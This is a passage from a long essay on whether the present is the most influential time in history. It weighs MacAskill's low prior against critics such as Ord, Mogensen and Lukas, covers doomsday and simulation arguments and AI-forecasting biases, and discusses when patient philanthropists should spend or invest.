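The gap is sometimes small. If humanity faces a steady 1% risk of extinction per century, the expected number of centuries is 100. Dividing one by that number gives 1%, while the correct answer is about 4.7%. The two differ by many orders of magnitude only when humanity may die out soon but could last almost indefinitely if it doesn't, as people who believe in a time of perils think.

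Mogensen applies this to MacAskill's million most influential people, counting only people alive now or in future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is the last, one person in 7,700 is among the top million. Multiplying by 10% gives a prior of 1 in 77,000, not counting the probability from longer futures. MacAskill's figure was one in a million trillion, so a 10% chance of extinction raises the prior by thirteen orders of magnitude.

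A prior of 1 in 77,000 still looks very low, and raising it to 10% would take a Bayes factor of more than 8,000. But the prior is divided by 7,700 only because the question is about a million people out of 7.7 billion. If you ask instead whether the most influential person from now on is already alive, the prior in Mogensen's case is at least 10%.

Including people who lived in the past would lower the number again. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen argues that this doesn't help MacAskill, because someone deciding whether to spend money now or pass it on needs to compare people alive now only with people who will live later. Mogensen adds that MacAskill himself thinks we are more influential than anyone who lived before us.

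MacAskill conceded Kiely's point about averages but replied that being the most influential person matters much less in a short future than in a vast one. He argued that longtermists should mainly consider the vast future, where the prior is as low as ever. Kiely answered that a future might be short only because people failed to stop a preventable disaster. Those people could have created a vast future, so their choice mattered enormously even though they wasted the chance.

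Kiely seems right about this. It would be strange to call people influential if they stop a plague that would have killed everyone, but not if they could have stopped it and didn't. MacAskill's own definition measures how much good people can do, whether or not they do it.

### Is it surprising that we are early?

Shlegeris thinks MacAskill has noticed something surprising but misidentified it. If humanity has a vast future, it is very surprising that you are among the first 100 billion or so people. Once you know that you are, it isn't very surprising that you are also influential. Early humans were so few that a volcanic eruption could have wiped them out, whereas people scattered across distant galaxies would mostly be out of reach of any single disaster.

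A commenter named Lukas worked this out in *The outside-view argument*. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ people will ever live. Let H be the ten billion most influential and E the hundred billion earliest. The chance that a randomly chosen person is in H is 10⁻⁹⁰, and the chance that they are in E is 10⁻⁸⁹. By Bayes's theorem,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × 10⁻⁹⁰ / 10⁻⁸⁹ = P(E given H) / 10

If half of the most influential people are among the earliest, an early person has a 5% chance of being among the most influential. The total number of people cancels out of this formula, so changing it from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10²⁴ would make no difference.

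MacAskill called Lukas's statement "very clear and exactly right" and agreed that being early is "an enormous update" in favour of being influential. He thinks the update is smaller than Ord's prior implies, partly because he would count all conscious beings as observers, and we are less early among them than among humans.

In 2019 he put the chance that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, though he called this range "very made-up". Moving from one in a hundred million to even 0.1% takes a Bayes factor of about 100,000. He thinks most of that comes from our being early, living on one planet and growing fast. Gregory Lewis, another critic, objected that people who worry about AI or engineered plagues already take these facts for granted, so they need to defend only the step from perhaps 0.1% to a substantial probability, not the much larger one from one in a hundred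 million.

Another commenter went further, noting that bacteria have outnumbered humans on Earth by more than 10²⁴ to one. If the reference class includes bacteria, it is extremely improbable that you are human. But you don't have to overcome that improbability before making a claim about human affairs, because you already know you're human, just as you already know roughly when you were born.

Shlegeris added that the argument also undermines the case for investing. If money can grow for centuries, people alive early can do far more good by saving than most people who ever live. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that we have unusual influence should find this hard to believe too. MacAskill avoids the contradiction by defining influence as only the good that people do by spending directly, but this doesn't justify saving to someone who is suspicious of *any* special role for early people.

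### Which claim is each number about?

The priors in this dispute range from 1 in a million trillion to 1 in 10, but they are answers to different questions.

| Who | Claim | Prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MacAskill | I am among the million most influential of a trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion |
| Ord, counting centuries | the first extinction or lock-in comes this century | about 1 in 2,000 |
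| Ord, counting lifetimes | the same | about 1 in 20 |
| Mogensen | I am among the million most influential people alive now or later, however many there are | at least 1 in 77,000 |
| Lukas | I am among the ten billion most influential, given that I am among the first hundred billion | at most 1 in 10 |

Ord's and MacAskill's claims need different kinds of prior, because Ord's is about when something first happens and MacAskill's is about when something is greatest. The first person to climb a mountain probably lived early in the history of climbing, since nobody can be first once someone else has climbed it, but the fastest climber could come at any time. Decisive events are like first ascents if they happen only once. However, a lock-in that nobody can steer would satisfy Ord's claim without making anyone influential in MacAskill's sense.

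Another commenter in *The outside-view argument* pointed out that a theory such as Bostrom's has many implications, and a critic can pick the one that sounds least likely. If a theory has a hundred implications, it wouldn't be surprising if one had odds of a hundred to one against it. Such a choice wouldn't explain a prior as low as one in a million trillion, but MacAskill also had to choose the number of people, the size of the top group and the definition of influence, and each choice affects the result.

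If the event is extinction, the two priors needn't conflict. Ord's rule is close to a version of the doomsday argument, which estimates how many people will ever live from how many have lived so far. In Gott's version, as *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) sets it out, there is a 95% chance that the total will be no more than 20 times the number so far. With 100 billion people born already, that means at most 2 trillion. A total of a trillion trillion has a chance of only one in ten trillion. Someone who reasons this way can agree with MacAskill that we are most unlikely to be the most influential people in a vast future, because they think a vast future is most unlikely. (Ord points out that the expected number of people is still infinite on this prior, since each tenfold larger future is only about ten times less likely. So it doesn't make preventing extinction pointless.)

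The conflict is real if the event is a lock-in that people can steer and trillions upon trillions of people live under the result. Anyone who gives such an event a 5% chance this century must give at least a 5% chance to a claim that is almost impossible under MacAskill's prior. Lukas's calculation shows that resolving the conflict requires settling how likely it is that the most influential people come early. If half of them do, an early person's chance of being one is 5%, and if one in a thousand does, it is 0.01%. MacAskill thinks that causation and the possibility of lock-in favour early people, while the growth of knowledge favours later ones. Neither the self-sampling assumption nor Laplace's rule determines how much weight each of these considerations deserves.

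## What else could explain why our time looks decisive?

MacAskill doubts that we live at the most influential time partly because he gives the claim a low prior. He also calls it "fishy", which he distinguishes from merely unlikely. A claim is fishy, in his sense, if some other reasonably plausible explanation would make the same evidence likely.

In his comparison with a pack of cards, a fair shuffle is as likely to produce perfect order as any particular jumbled order, but perfect order could also mean that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if you had initially put the chance of that at one in a million, seeing the cards in perfect order would make it about 10⁶² times more likely than a fair shuffle.

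MacAskill thinks people who conclude that they live at the most influential time in a vast history should suspect their reasoning in the same way. He would be less suspicious if he had concluded that he lived in the 1,047th most influential century, because no common bias leads people to that answer.

### How often have people been wrong about this?

The most ordinary alternative is that people misread the signs. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill roughly estimates how much this matters. He assumes that we would certainly see signs if our time were decisive, and that there would still be a 1% chance of seeing equally convincing signs if it weren't. The signs are then 100 times more probable if the claim is true (a Bayes factor of 100), which raises his 2019 prior of 1 in 100,000 to only 1 in 1,000.

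At a rate of 1%, people would have had similar but misleading evidence in only one of the past hundred centuries. The historical record suggests that this happened more often.

| When | What seemed decisive | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, 3rd century BC | Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other states before they could unite | Qin conquered them and soon fell, but emperors ruled China for most of the next 2,100 years |
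| 1st century AD | many Christians expected Christ to return within their lifetimes | he did not return, but Christianity became the world's largest religion |
| United States, late 18th century | John Adams thought a bad start for its institutions might be almost impossible to correct | its constitution has lasted, with amendments, for over two centuries |
| United States, 1844 | followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ on 22 October | nothing happened that day |
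| Since 1949 | two superpowers could destroy each other with nuclear weapons | no nuclear war so far |

Our time may look decisive because of salience bias, the tendency to overrate whatever is happening around us. As an example, MacAskill quotes Li Si, who told his ruler, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." MacAskill adds that people who want more done about extinction, himself included, may unknowingly look harder for evidence that the danger is great.

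His own examples of times that would have looked decisive include the lives of Moses, the Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars. If we count one century for each of these seven and add Li Si's, eight centuries in a hundred would have looked decisive. The Bayes factor then falls to 12.5, and the probability rises only to about 1 in 8,000.

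But this result depends on what counts as a sign. If a widespread feeling counts, false alarms are extremely common. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American adults said humanity was living in the end times. If 39% of people feel that way in any period, the feeling has a Bayes factor of at most 2.6, so it is very weak evidence.

Past false alarms are a reason to distrust the feeling that our time is decisive, but they have little bearing on specific evidence. Nobody in the Reformation had weapons that could destroy civilisation, or machines that did scientific research. Similarly, a man who has wrongly thought ten times that he was having a heart attack should still go to hospital if a heart trace is abnormal the eleventh time.

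So if the evidence is of a new kind, earlier false alarms neither limit the Bayes factor to 100 nor show that it is higher. Even if none of the past hundred centuries had misleading evidence of this kind, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, just as a small medical trial can't rule out rare side effects. The case for a much larger Bayes factor has to come from an understanding of the technology, which is where MacAskill thinks people's judgement is least reliable. People can't check that an AI could control the world for a billion years the way they can check that nuclear weapons exist.

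Some of the earlier alarms were partly right. Li Si was right that Qin could conquer its rivals, but wrong about the 10,000 ages. MacAskill thinks the colonial period and the Second World War would have misled people into believing they were at the hinge of history, but he also lists both among the times that may really have been unusually influential. These views are consistent, because people could have been right that their time mattered enormously and wrong only in thinking it mattered most.

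MacAskill doesn't think it helps to claim only that our time is one of the most influential, rather than the most influential. He argues that a better time to spend money could still lie ahead, and that being among the ten most influential times is only ten times more likely than being the most influential.

The nuclear case shows how hard it is to tell whether an alarm was false. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1949, the chance of avoiding one until now would still be 46%. Predictions of human extinction are even harder to judge, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Every such prediction on record must therefore have failed so far, whether it was foolish or the danger was real and people were lucky. Failed predictions of permanent world rule are more informative, since people would have survived to notice if one had come true.

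People have often been too frightened of new technology. MacAskill mentions trains, bicycles and the manure from horse-drawn carts. He admits that these are anecdotes and would like someone to study how often people overreact and underreact. Asbestos and leaded petrol are examples of underreaction.

False alarms also matter much less to anyone who starts from Ord's prior of 1 in 20. Even a Bayes factor of 12.5 raises that prior to about 40%.

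### Do people expect AI to arrive in time to save them?

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a world full of suffering will soon give way to a perfect one where people live on in new bodies. The resemblance suggests a motive for accepting their forecasts on weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, since engineers might build something that believers have long hoped for.

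If that motive is strong, people should tend to predict the great event for just before they expect to die. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had looked at people who publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

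In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. For 55 of these predictions, they could also estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that date with the predicted one.

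Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If forecasters had scattered their dates evenly over the sixty years around their deaths, about a sixth would have fallen in that window, so the data give the law little support. AI Impacts reached the same conclusion from a later version of the data, in which a forecaster's age had almost no correlation with how soon they expected AI (−0.017).

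The test is less conclusive about the singularity. Wishful thinking could affect predictions of mind uploading more than predictions of human-level AI, because uploading might keep people alive and human-level AI wouldn't necessarily do so. Kelly's own small search for predictions of the singularity found only that many people expected it within their lifetimes. That is a much weaker pattern, which young people could easily fit without any wishful thinking.

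Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different pattern, in which forecasters always predict AI in about twenty years. Roughly a third of all the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. A forecast like that makes forecasters' work seem relevant, but nobody can prove it wrong until late in their careers. The fifteen predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts predict AI no differently from other people, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala, who both accept the correction, had apparently used a column for how people arrived at their predictions, so Good and Kurzweil were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by people working on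 human-level AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

Many people in 2026 forecast a break within two to five years. These forecasts don't fit the twenty-year pattern, and the people who made them risk embarrassment soon. But recent short-range forecasts have a poor record. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that the predictions about 2025 it evaluated had mostly overestimated progress. This is a reason to move the forecast dates somewhat later, but errors about one year don't show that forecasts for the next twenty are wrong.

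### Are we early in a long history or midway through a short one?

People may also be right about the danger but wrong to expect a vast future after it. In that case, we would not be extraordinarily early or influential among trillions of people, because those people would never exist.

The doomsday argument holds that a short future for humanity is more likely than it seems. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed it, and others reached similar versions independently. If an urn contains either ten numbered balls or a thousand, and you draw number 7, you should now think it much more likely that the urn holds ten, because number 7 would be a rare draw from a thousand. The argument applies this reasoning to your place in the order of human births, which corresponds to the number on the ball.

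In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) works through an example with two possible futures. In the short one, 200 billion people ever live, and in the long one, 200 trillion. Suppose that after studying wars, plagues and asteroids, you think the short future has a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who ever lives, so a birth rank near 100 billion is 1,000 times more probable in the short future, which has a thousandth as many people. The odds of the short future rise to 1,000 to 99, or about 91%.

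The doomsday argument depends on who counts as a person, but the exact number of past births (Olum uses 60 billion) doesn't matter here. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that the same individual can carry out one doomsday analysis for *Homo sapiens* and another for the whole genus *Homo*. Bostrom thinks the argument fails because it depends so heavily on this choice. Mogensen finds this objection less convincing, since anyone who learns from frequencies must decide what to count.

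Gott also applied his version to time instead of births. If we are observing humanity at a random point in its history, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it. Taking humanity to be 200,000 years old, he inferred that it probably has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left. That range is so wide that it hardly helps in judging whether the next century is dangerous.

The best-known reply relies on the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possibilities in which more people exist. In Olum's example, the long future contains 1,000 times as many people, so the assumption lowers the odds of a short future from 1:99 to 1:99,000. Taking your birth rank into account then multiplies the odds by 1,000. This returns them to 1:99, the 1% chance estimated from the evidence about wars and plagues.

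This cancellation is exact, so the disagreement is over whether to accept the assumption. Olum defends it with a thought experiment. You are one of many volunteers, each in a separate waiting room. The experimenter tosses a coin and moves ten volunteers into numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in room 7.

If she picked people at random, you were 100 times more likely to be picked if the coin landed tails. That exactly offsets the evidence from the low number on your door, so heads and tails are equally likely. But if she had decided to include you however the coin landed, being picked is no evidence, and the low number makes heads 99% likely. Olum thinks existing is like being picked at random. To use the doomsday argument, you would have to believe that you were bound to exist, although most people in a larger population were not.

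He also argues that the doomsday argument absurdly implies that people could make a star less likely to explode by deciding how they would respond. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth but not kill everyone. People firmly resolve to colonise space if it explodes, and not otherwise. If colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000, doomsday reasoning cuts the chance of an explosion from 90% to about 0.9%.

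But the self-indication assumption leads to strange results too. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, physicists have two theories left, and one implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells the physicists not to run the experiment that would decide between the theories because, under the assumption, the one with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* concludes that the arguments for the assumption fail and that opponents of the doomsday argument need another reply. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) notes that Bostrom rejects the assumption without accepting the doomsday conclusion.

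### Does a second doomsday argument survive?

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) thinks the self-indication assumption defeats the original doomsday argument but not one based on our importance. He defines a person's importance as how much they could change the expected value of all of history, whether or not they do.

Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that the ten billion who live through the time of perils are the most important. They would make up 10% of the smaller population but only 0.01% of the larger one. You are therefore 1,000 times more likely to be one of them if the future is short. If you first thought a short future had a 5% chance, learning that you are one of them should raise your estimate to 98%.

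Mogensen argues that self-indication can't cancel this as well, because the advantage it gives to a large population is already cancelled by your knowledge that you are here, now. Exactly one person occupies this place however long humanity lasts, and it's less surprising that you are that person if there are fewer people. Your birth rank adds no further evidence, because being here already implies that you were born before all the people who exist only if the future is long. But your importance doesn't follow from being here, so he counts it as new evidence.

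| Step in Mogensen's argument | Odds of a short future | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary evidence about the danger | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Apply self-indication | 1 to 19,000 | 0.005% |
| Learn that you are here, now | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Learn your birth rank | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Learn that you are very important | 1,000 to 19 | 98% |

The last step looks mistaken. Once you know you were born before anyone who exists only in the long future, you know you are one of the first 100 billion people. In Mogensen's example, ten billion of them are very important however long humanity lasts. Your chance of being very important is therefore 10% in either case, so learning that you are very important doesn't change the odds, and the last row should still be 1 to 19. This holds as long as importance is equally likely, given your location, in both futures, even if your location doesn't determine whether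 you are important.

If you reject self-indication, your birth rank alone raises the chance of a short future to 98% in this example, and your importance again does not raise it further. The second argument is therefore no stronger than the first in this simple model.

Mogensen himself leans towards avoiding his conclusion another way, by supposing that we are less important than we seem. Perhaps institutions are so slow and the world so complicated that nothing we do changes the risk. Supposing instead that the risk stays high forever wouldn't help much, because at 15% a century humanity would more likely than not die out within 450 years.

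We might be that powerless, but the reasons to think so have to come from politics and history. Becoming less important wouldn't change anyone's birth rank, so it doesn't answer the original doomsday argument.

### Is someone simulating this period?

A stranger explanation is that our time looks decisive because we are in a simulation of a decisive time. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if advanced civilisations commonly run detailed simulations of their ancestors, simulated people could greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. In his 2019 post, MacAskill adds that the simulators would probably be most interested in the most influential period, just as historians today write far more about the industrial revolution than about Indonesia in the fourth century. So if our time seems decisive, that is a reason to suspect we are simulated.

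Living in a time that seems decisive is weaker evidence that you are simulated if ordinary times often seem decisive too. Suppose you start with a 1% chance of being simulated, and half of all simulated people live in times that seem decisive. If only 1% of unsimulated people do, the chance that you are simulated rises to 34%. If 8% of them do, it rises to only about 6%. People who think many past times wrongly seemed decisive should therefore give the simulation argument less weight.

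MacAskill uses the simulation argument to argue about what people should do. If we are simulated, our future is probably short, and preventing extinction may achieve little because the simulators can run something else afterwards. He concludes that evidence for a decisive time shouldn't greatly raise our confidence that we are both at a decisive time and not simulated, which is the combination that matters for action. But he is reluctant to take the simulation argument very seriously, because there is a more banal explanation, which is that the arguments for a decisive time aren't very good. His later chapter makes two arguments against the claim, and neither is the simulation argument.

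Nobody has shown that computers could produce conscious people or that the simulators would want to create them, both of which the argument requires. A historian might learn enough from a model with no conscious people in it, and a decent society might forbid simulating wars and plagues because the victims would really suffer.

If the simulators are descended from people like us, some of those people must have survived the original period. They would have seen the same evidence as their simulated copies. If they had all decided they were probably simulated and stopped trying to prevent disasters, there might have been no descendants to run the simulations.

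Even a high chance that we are simulated may not change much for a longtermist. If that chance is 99.9%, preventing extinction is worth at least a thousandth of what it otherwise would be. With a trillion trillion future people at stake, that is still equivalent to a billion trillion people.

### Is there an ordinary view of the future?

All these explanations start from the thought that it would be strange to live at the decisive time. Karnofsky (2021) agrees in *All possible views about humanity's future are wild*. He argues that technology for rapid expansion through the galaxy could arrive this century and so determine the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. He says he doubted such claims for years, probably mainly because they seemed so wild.

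He replies that the alternatives are strange too. If expansion takes 100,000 years instead of a few decades, and the resulting civilisation lasts ten billion years, we still live in the first 0.001% of its history. Someone who finds such a special position suspicious can't avoid it by assuming slower progress.

This weakens the comparison with the cards. A perfectly ordered pack is suspicious because there is an ordinary explanation for it. If every reasonable view of the future puts us somewhere extraordinary, we can't reject one of them just because it is strange.

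The least strange view of humanity's future is probably that we never leave the solar system and eventually die out. MacAskill puts the lifespan of a typical mammal species at around half a million years, and humans have already lasted about 300,000, so our place in that history would be unremarkable. This outcome would be surprising only if you were already confident that people could settle the galaxy and would want to.

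Even if Karnofsky is right that we must be living at a strange time, that time could be very long. If expansion into space is 100,000 years away, people in any of the thousand centuries before it could look at the empty galaxy and conclude that they were astonishingly early.

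## Can people today do more good than people who come later?

Anyone who thinks we live astonishingly early still has to decide whether to spend their money now, for example on preventing engineered plagues, or invest it and leave a larger sum to people in 2226. MacAskill designed influentialness, his measure of a time's importance, to help with this choice. It is how much expected good someone can do at that time by directly spending a unit of resources rather than investing it. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he calls one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living in the first, on condition that she spends it rather than investing it.

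This measures what one unit can do, so a time can be full of great events and still rank low. The twentieth century may have mattered more than the seventeenth, but the seventeenth had about a fifth as many people, so a single altruist might have been able to do more then.

Influentialness also depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Suppose someone in 1910 knew what Hitler would do and had a chance to discourage him from entering politics, but did not take it. MacAskill would call that person highly influential.

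A pivotal time isn't influential if nobody knows what to do, which is why MacAskill's hunter-gatherer had so little influence. We might be in a similar position if we can't predict what our actions will do, or are wrong about which outcomes are good. If a decision now is worth 100 when people get it right and −100 when they get it wrong, and they have a 50% chance of getting it right, spending money on it has an expected value of zero. People in 2100 might face a decision worth only 10 or −10, but have an 80% chance of getting it right. The same money would then have an expected value of 6 if they spent it.

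Opportunities to do good, like knowledge, can change. Suppose the most good you can do with some money now is 1 unit. If there is an even chance that someone later could do 2 units of good with it, and otherwise only 0.5, the average is 1.25, so it is better to pass the money on. If the chance of doing 2 units is only 10%, the average is 0.65, so it is better to spend the money now.

### Two hundred years at 5%

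At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Much of that growth only matches growth in the world economy, so MacAskill also compares the fund with the economy. He expects investments to grow faster than the economy does. If the fund grows one percentage point a year faster than the economy, its share of the economy becomes about seven times larger over the same period.

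Which figure matters depends on what the money is for. If a vaccine costs the same in 2226 as now, a fund 17,000 times larger can buy 17,000 times as many doses. If the fund has to outbid other people, for instance to influence a government, its share of total wealth matters more, and that share grows only sevenfold. Even then, spending now would have to be more than seven times as influential as spending in 2226 to make up for the lost growth.

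A longtermist who waits to act loses very little of the future. If civilisation lasts a billion years, a 200-year delay is 0.00002% of it. Investment needn't be financial, since MacAskill also counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists.

### Would you trust someone from 1600 with your money?

MacAskill also argues from history that later people will be more influential than we are. He claims that influentialness has risen over time, mainly because people have gained knowledge and opportunities, and he expects all three to keep increasing. This argument doesn't depend on the very low prior he gives to our living at the decisive time.

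MacAskill asks whether we would want a well-educated European in 1600 to spend money on doing good, or to pass it on to us. That person had few ways to affect the long-run future. Nobody knew that an asteroid or a supervolcano could end civilisation, and nobody could have done anything about it. Educated people believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. Most importantly, in his view, they thought slavery was natural and approved of torturing heretics, so their ideas about what counted as doing good would have been very different from ours.

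MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear, because people by then could have known that new technology might threaten humanity's survival. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had identified possible dangers from AI before 1970. But scientists didn't work out the idea of a nuclear winter until the 1980s, and they came to agree that humans were changing the climate only between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, the study of how to value the lives of people who may or may not exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill doubts that anyone would reliably have put existential risk ahead of other causes without that field.

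He finds the same pattern in efforts to help people alive at the time, even though one might expect influence to have fallen as the world got richer. In the 1920s nobody could buy cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people. By the 1970s donors could help eradicate smallpox, but they couldn't easily have predicted that this would succeed when so much other aid failed.

Future people may also be much smarter than we are, through enhancement, better education or AI tools. They may have solved problems we haven't, such as how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If we are as wrong about morality as people were in 1600, even our best efforts to do good could do harm.

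At some point, though, spending will do more good than continuing to save. MacAskill expects learning to slow down eventually, and thinks it may have been slowing for fifty years. Each generation that waits also leaves less of the future to influence.

The weakness of the argument is that a trend can't show when it will end. If a lock-in this century is going to remove most of the choices, influentialness will peak then, but it would still have risen in the same way until now. Knowledge could keep growing after the lock-in, but people would have much less chance to use it.

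### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen finds the argument unclear because expected good depends on whose beliefs we use to estimate it. MacAskill says that we should use our own, even for people in other times. But by our beliefs, a European in 1600 could have done enormous good by persuading midwives to wash their hands, and her ignorance of this didn't reduce the expected value of doing it.

Moral error raises a similar problem. If influentialness depends on what people *can* do, a slave trader's beliefs didn't reduce his influentialness, because he could still have spent his fortune on freeing slaves. His beliefs only made him less likely to do so. Yet MacAskill treats moral progress as the main reason influentialness has risen.

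Mogensen offers a fix for both problems, crediting a referee and Ben Eggleston. We could ask how much good people *would* have done if they had tried to do as much as possible. We would use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and ours to judge the result. For example, a pious donor in 1600 might have paid for a witch hunt, which we would count as harm. This seems a good fix because it is close to what someone deciding whether to pass money on needs to know.

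He thinks the distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count spreading lasting values through a church as direct spending. It isn't clear how MacAskill would classify *money* spent on recruiting altruists, or time spent making existing ones more powerful. The natural rule is that an investment is anything people do for the sake of the distant future. But longtermists do nearly everything for that reason, so under this rule they would always be investing and would never have to choose between investing and spending.

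Even with a clear line, MacAskill's trend covers only direct spending, not investing. If investing has always done exactly as much good as direct spending, then a rise in the good that direct spending does gives nobody a reason to save. Mogensen is right that this is possible, but it requires a lot of savings to be lost or misused. If money saved in 1600 had reached 1700 safely, with interest, and each coin did more good by then, saving would have been better than spending.

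Mogensen also uses MacAskill's reasoning about priors against him. The historical argument implies that we are more influential than everyone who lived before us, which the self-sampling assumption also makes improbable. A real trend would require people in 1600 to have been more influential than people in 1200, and MacAskill says little about whether they were.

### What if the money never arrives?

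People can't use our savings if humanity has died out, and savings may achieve little after a lock-in. But the chance of extinction alone doesn't greatly reduce the expected return. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied to each of the next two centuries, there would be a 69% chance that someone was left to receive the money, and the expected gain would fall from 17,000-fold to about 12,000-fold. A bigger drawback of saving is that the money might have prevented the catastrophe if spent now. How much this matters depends on how far spending can reduce the risk and how good the future would be.

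Theft and misuse could cost more. A government might seize the fund, or its trustees might come to care about something else. With a 1% chance each year of losing everything, the fund would have only a 13% chance of surviving for 200 years. On average it would still grow more than 2,000-fold, but its expected share of the world economy would be slightly smaller than at the start, because the 1% annual risk cancels a one-point lead over economic growth.

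Another objection is that people can affect the future but not the past. People in 1600 could affect us and we can't affect them, so Mogensen finds it surprising that we would have more influence than they did. We could have more only because MacAskill's definition of influence excludes investment. If earlier people improved the world by shaping later people's goals and opportunities, much of that good may count as a return on investment.

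MacAskill replies that having more of history ahead makes little difference by itself, since the first person ever born has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person. He is right if influence depends only on the number of later lives. But someone who lives before a lock-in may be able to change all the lives that follow, which people born after it may have no way to do for even one.

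### When should a patient giver spend?

MacAskill takes the idea of influentialness from the economist Philip Trammell's work on the timing of philanthropy. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell studies givers who must decide how much to spend now when less patient people fund the same cause. In MacAskill's summary of the basic model, the good done at any time depends on how much the giver spends, how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and how influential the time is.

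A formula in Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) shows how these things fit together. He derives it for a household spending its own savings, but it also fits a giver who is the only funder of a cause. The best share of the fund to spend each year is

(*rγ* − *r* + *δ*)/*γ*

where *r* is the rate of return and *δ* is how much less the giver values good done a year later. An annual chance of extinction is one reason for *δ* to be above zero. As in the model of safety spending, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value. The table assumes a 5% return.

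| *γ* | Patient giver (*δ* = 0.2%) | Impatient giver (*δ* = 5%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | always better to wait longer | 5% a year |
| 1 | 0.2% a year | 5% a year |
| 2 | 2.6% a year | 5% a year |

A steady change in influentialness has the same effect as a change in *δ*. With *γ* at 2, if influentialness rises by 1% a year, as MacAskill's argument from history might suggest, the patient giver should spend 2.1% a year instead of 2.6%. If it falls by 3% a year because the best opportunities are disappearing, she should spend 4.1%. Both rates are far below giving everything away at once, because the formula assumes that money spent too quickly does less good.

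The answer becomes more extreme when two people fund the same cause. In Trammell's simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient funder pays for everything after it. Before that date, the patient funder has no reason to contribute because she thinks the other is already spending too much. Knowing this, the impatient funder can spend even faster and leave the later years to her.

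This affects how governments should regulate charitable funds. In June 2021 two American senators proposed a law that would require payouts from donor-advised funds, accounts where donors set money aside for charities they will choose later. These accounts then held almost $150 billion. In Trammell's model, such saving can be a sensible response to impatience, though critics call it an excuse to withhold money from charity. In the model, a very patient funder who controls a tiny share of a cause's money would give up nearly all of that share to avoid a minimum payout.

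In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, Trammell says he thinks patient givers should save their money for dangers that other people neglect because the harm comes much later. He doubted that COVID-19 was a reason for them to start spending, because most of its damage would come within a few years, so governments and impatient donors would already want to pay to reduce it.

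### From centuries to years

As forecasters have come to expect advanced AI sooner, the debate has shifted from whether to save for two centuries to whether to save for three years.

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, works out how fast to give away money he earned at a technology start-up. He assumes the money will be useless after the singularity and wants to give an equal amount each year until then. If the singularity were five years away, he would give 20% a year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. If both are equally likely, he divides the money between the two plans, giving 15% of it a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. For a wider range of dates with a median seven years away, he would start at around 20% and give less each year.

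Such results depend heavily on the model. An older post, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommends spending only 5% a year for the first decade if advanced AI is about a decade away, and nothing for fifty years if it is a century away.

MacAskill also expects AI soon, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In July 2026 he discussed unfinished research on the question with his colleague Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* He argues that large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, not before it. By then their investments might have grown 10- to 100-fold, and AI workers could do jobs that charities now struggle to fill. He therefore thinks money may do the most good when the singularity arrives, which is when Dickens assumes it stops mattering.

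The expected returns are doubtful. A commenter on Dickens's post reasons that AI and related industries make up about 3% of the world's capital and could grow to most of it, which would give investors about 30 times their money. But today's shareholders would get all of that only if new companies and investors took none of it. Dickens replies that if everyone can see that AI shares have done well, their price should already reflect it.

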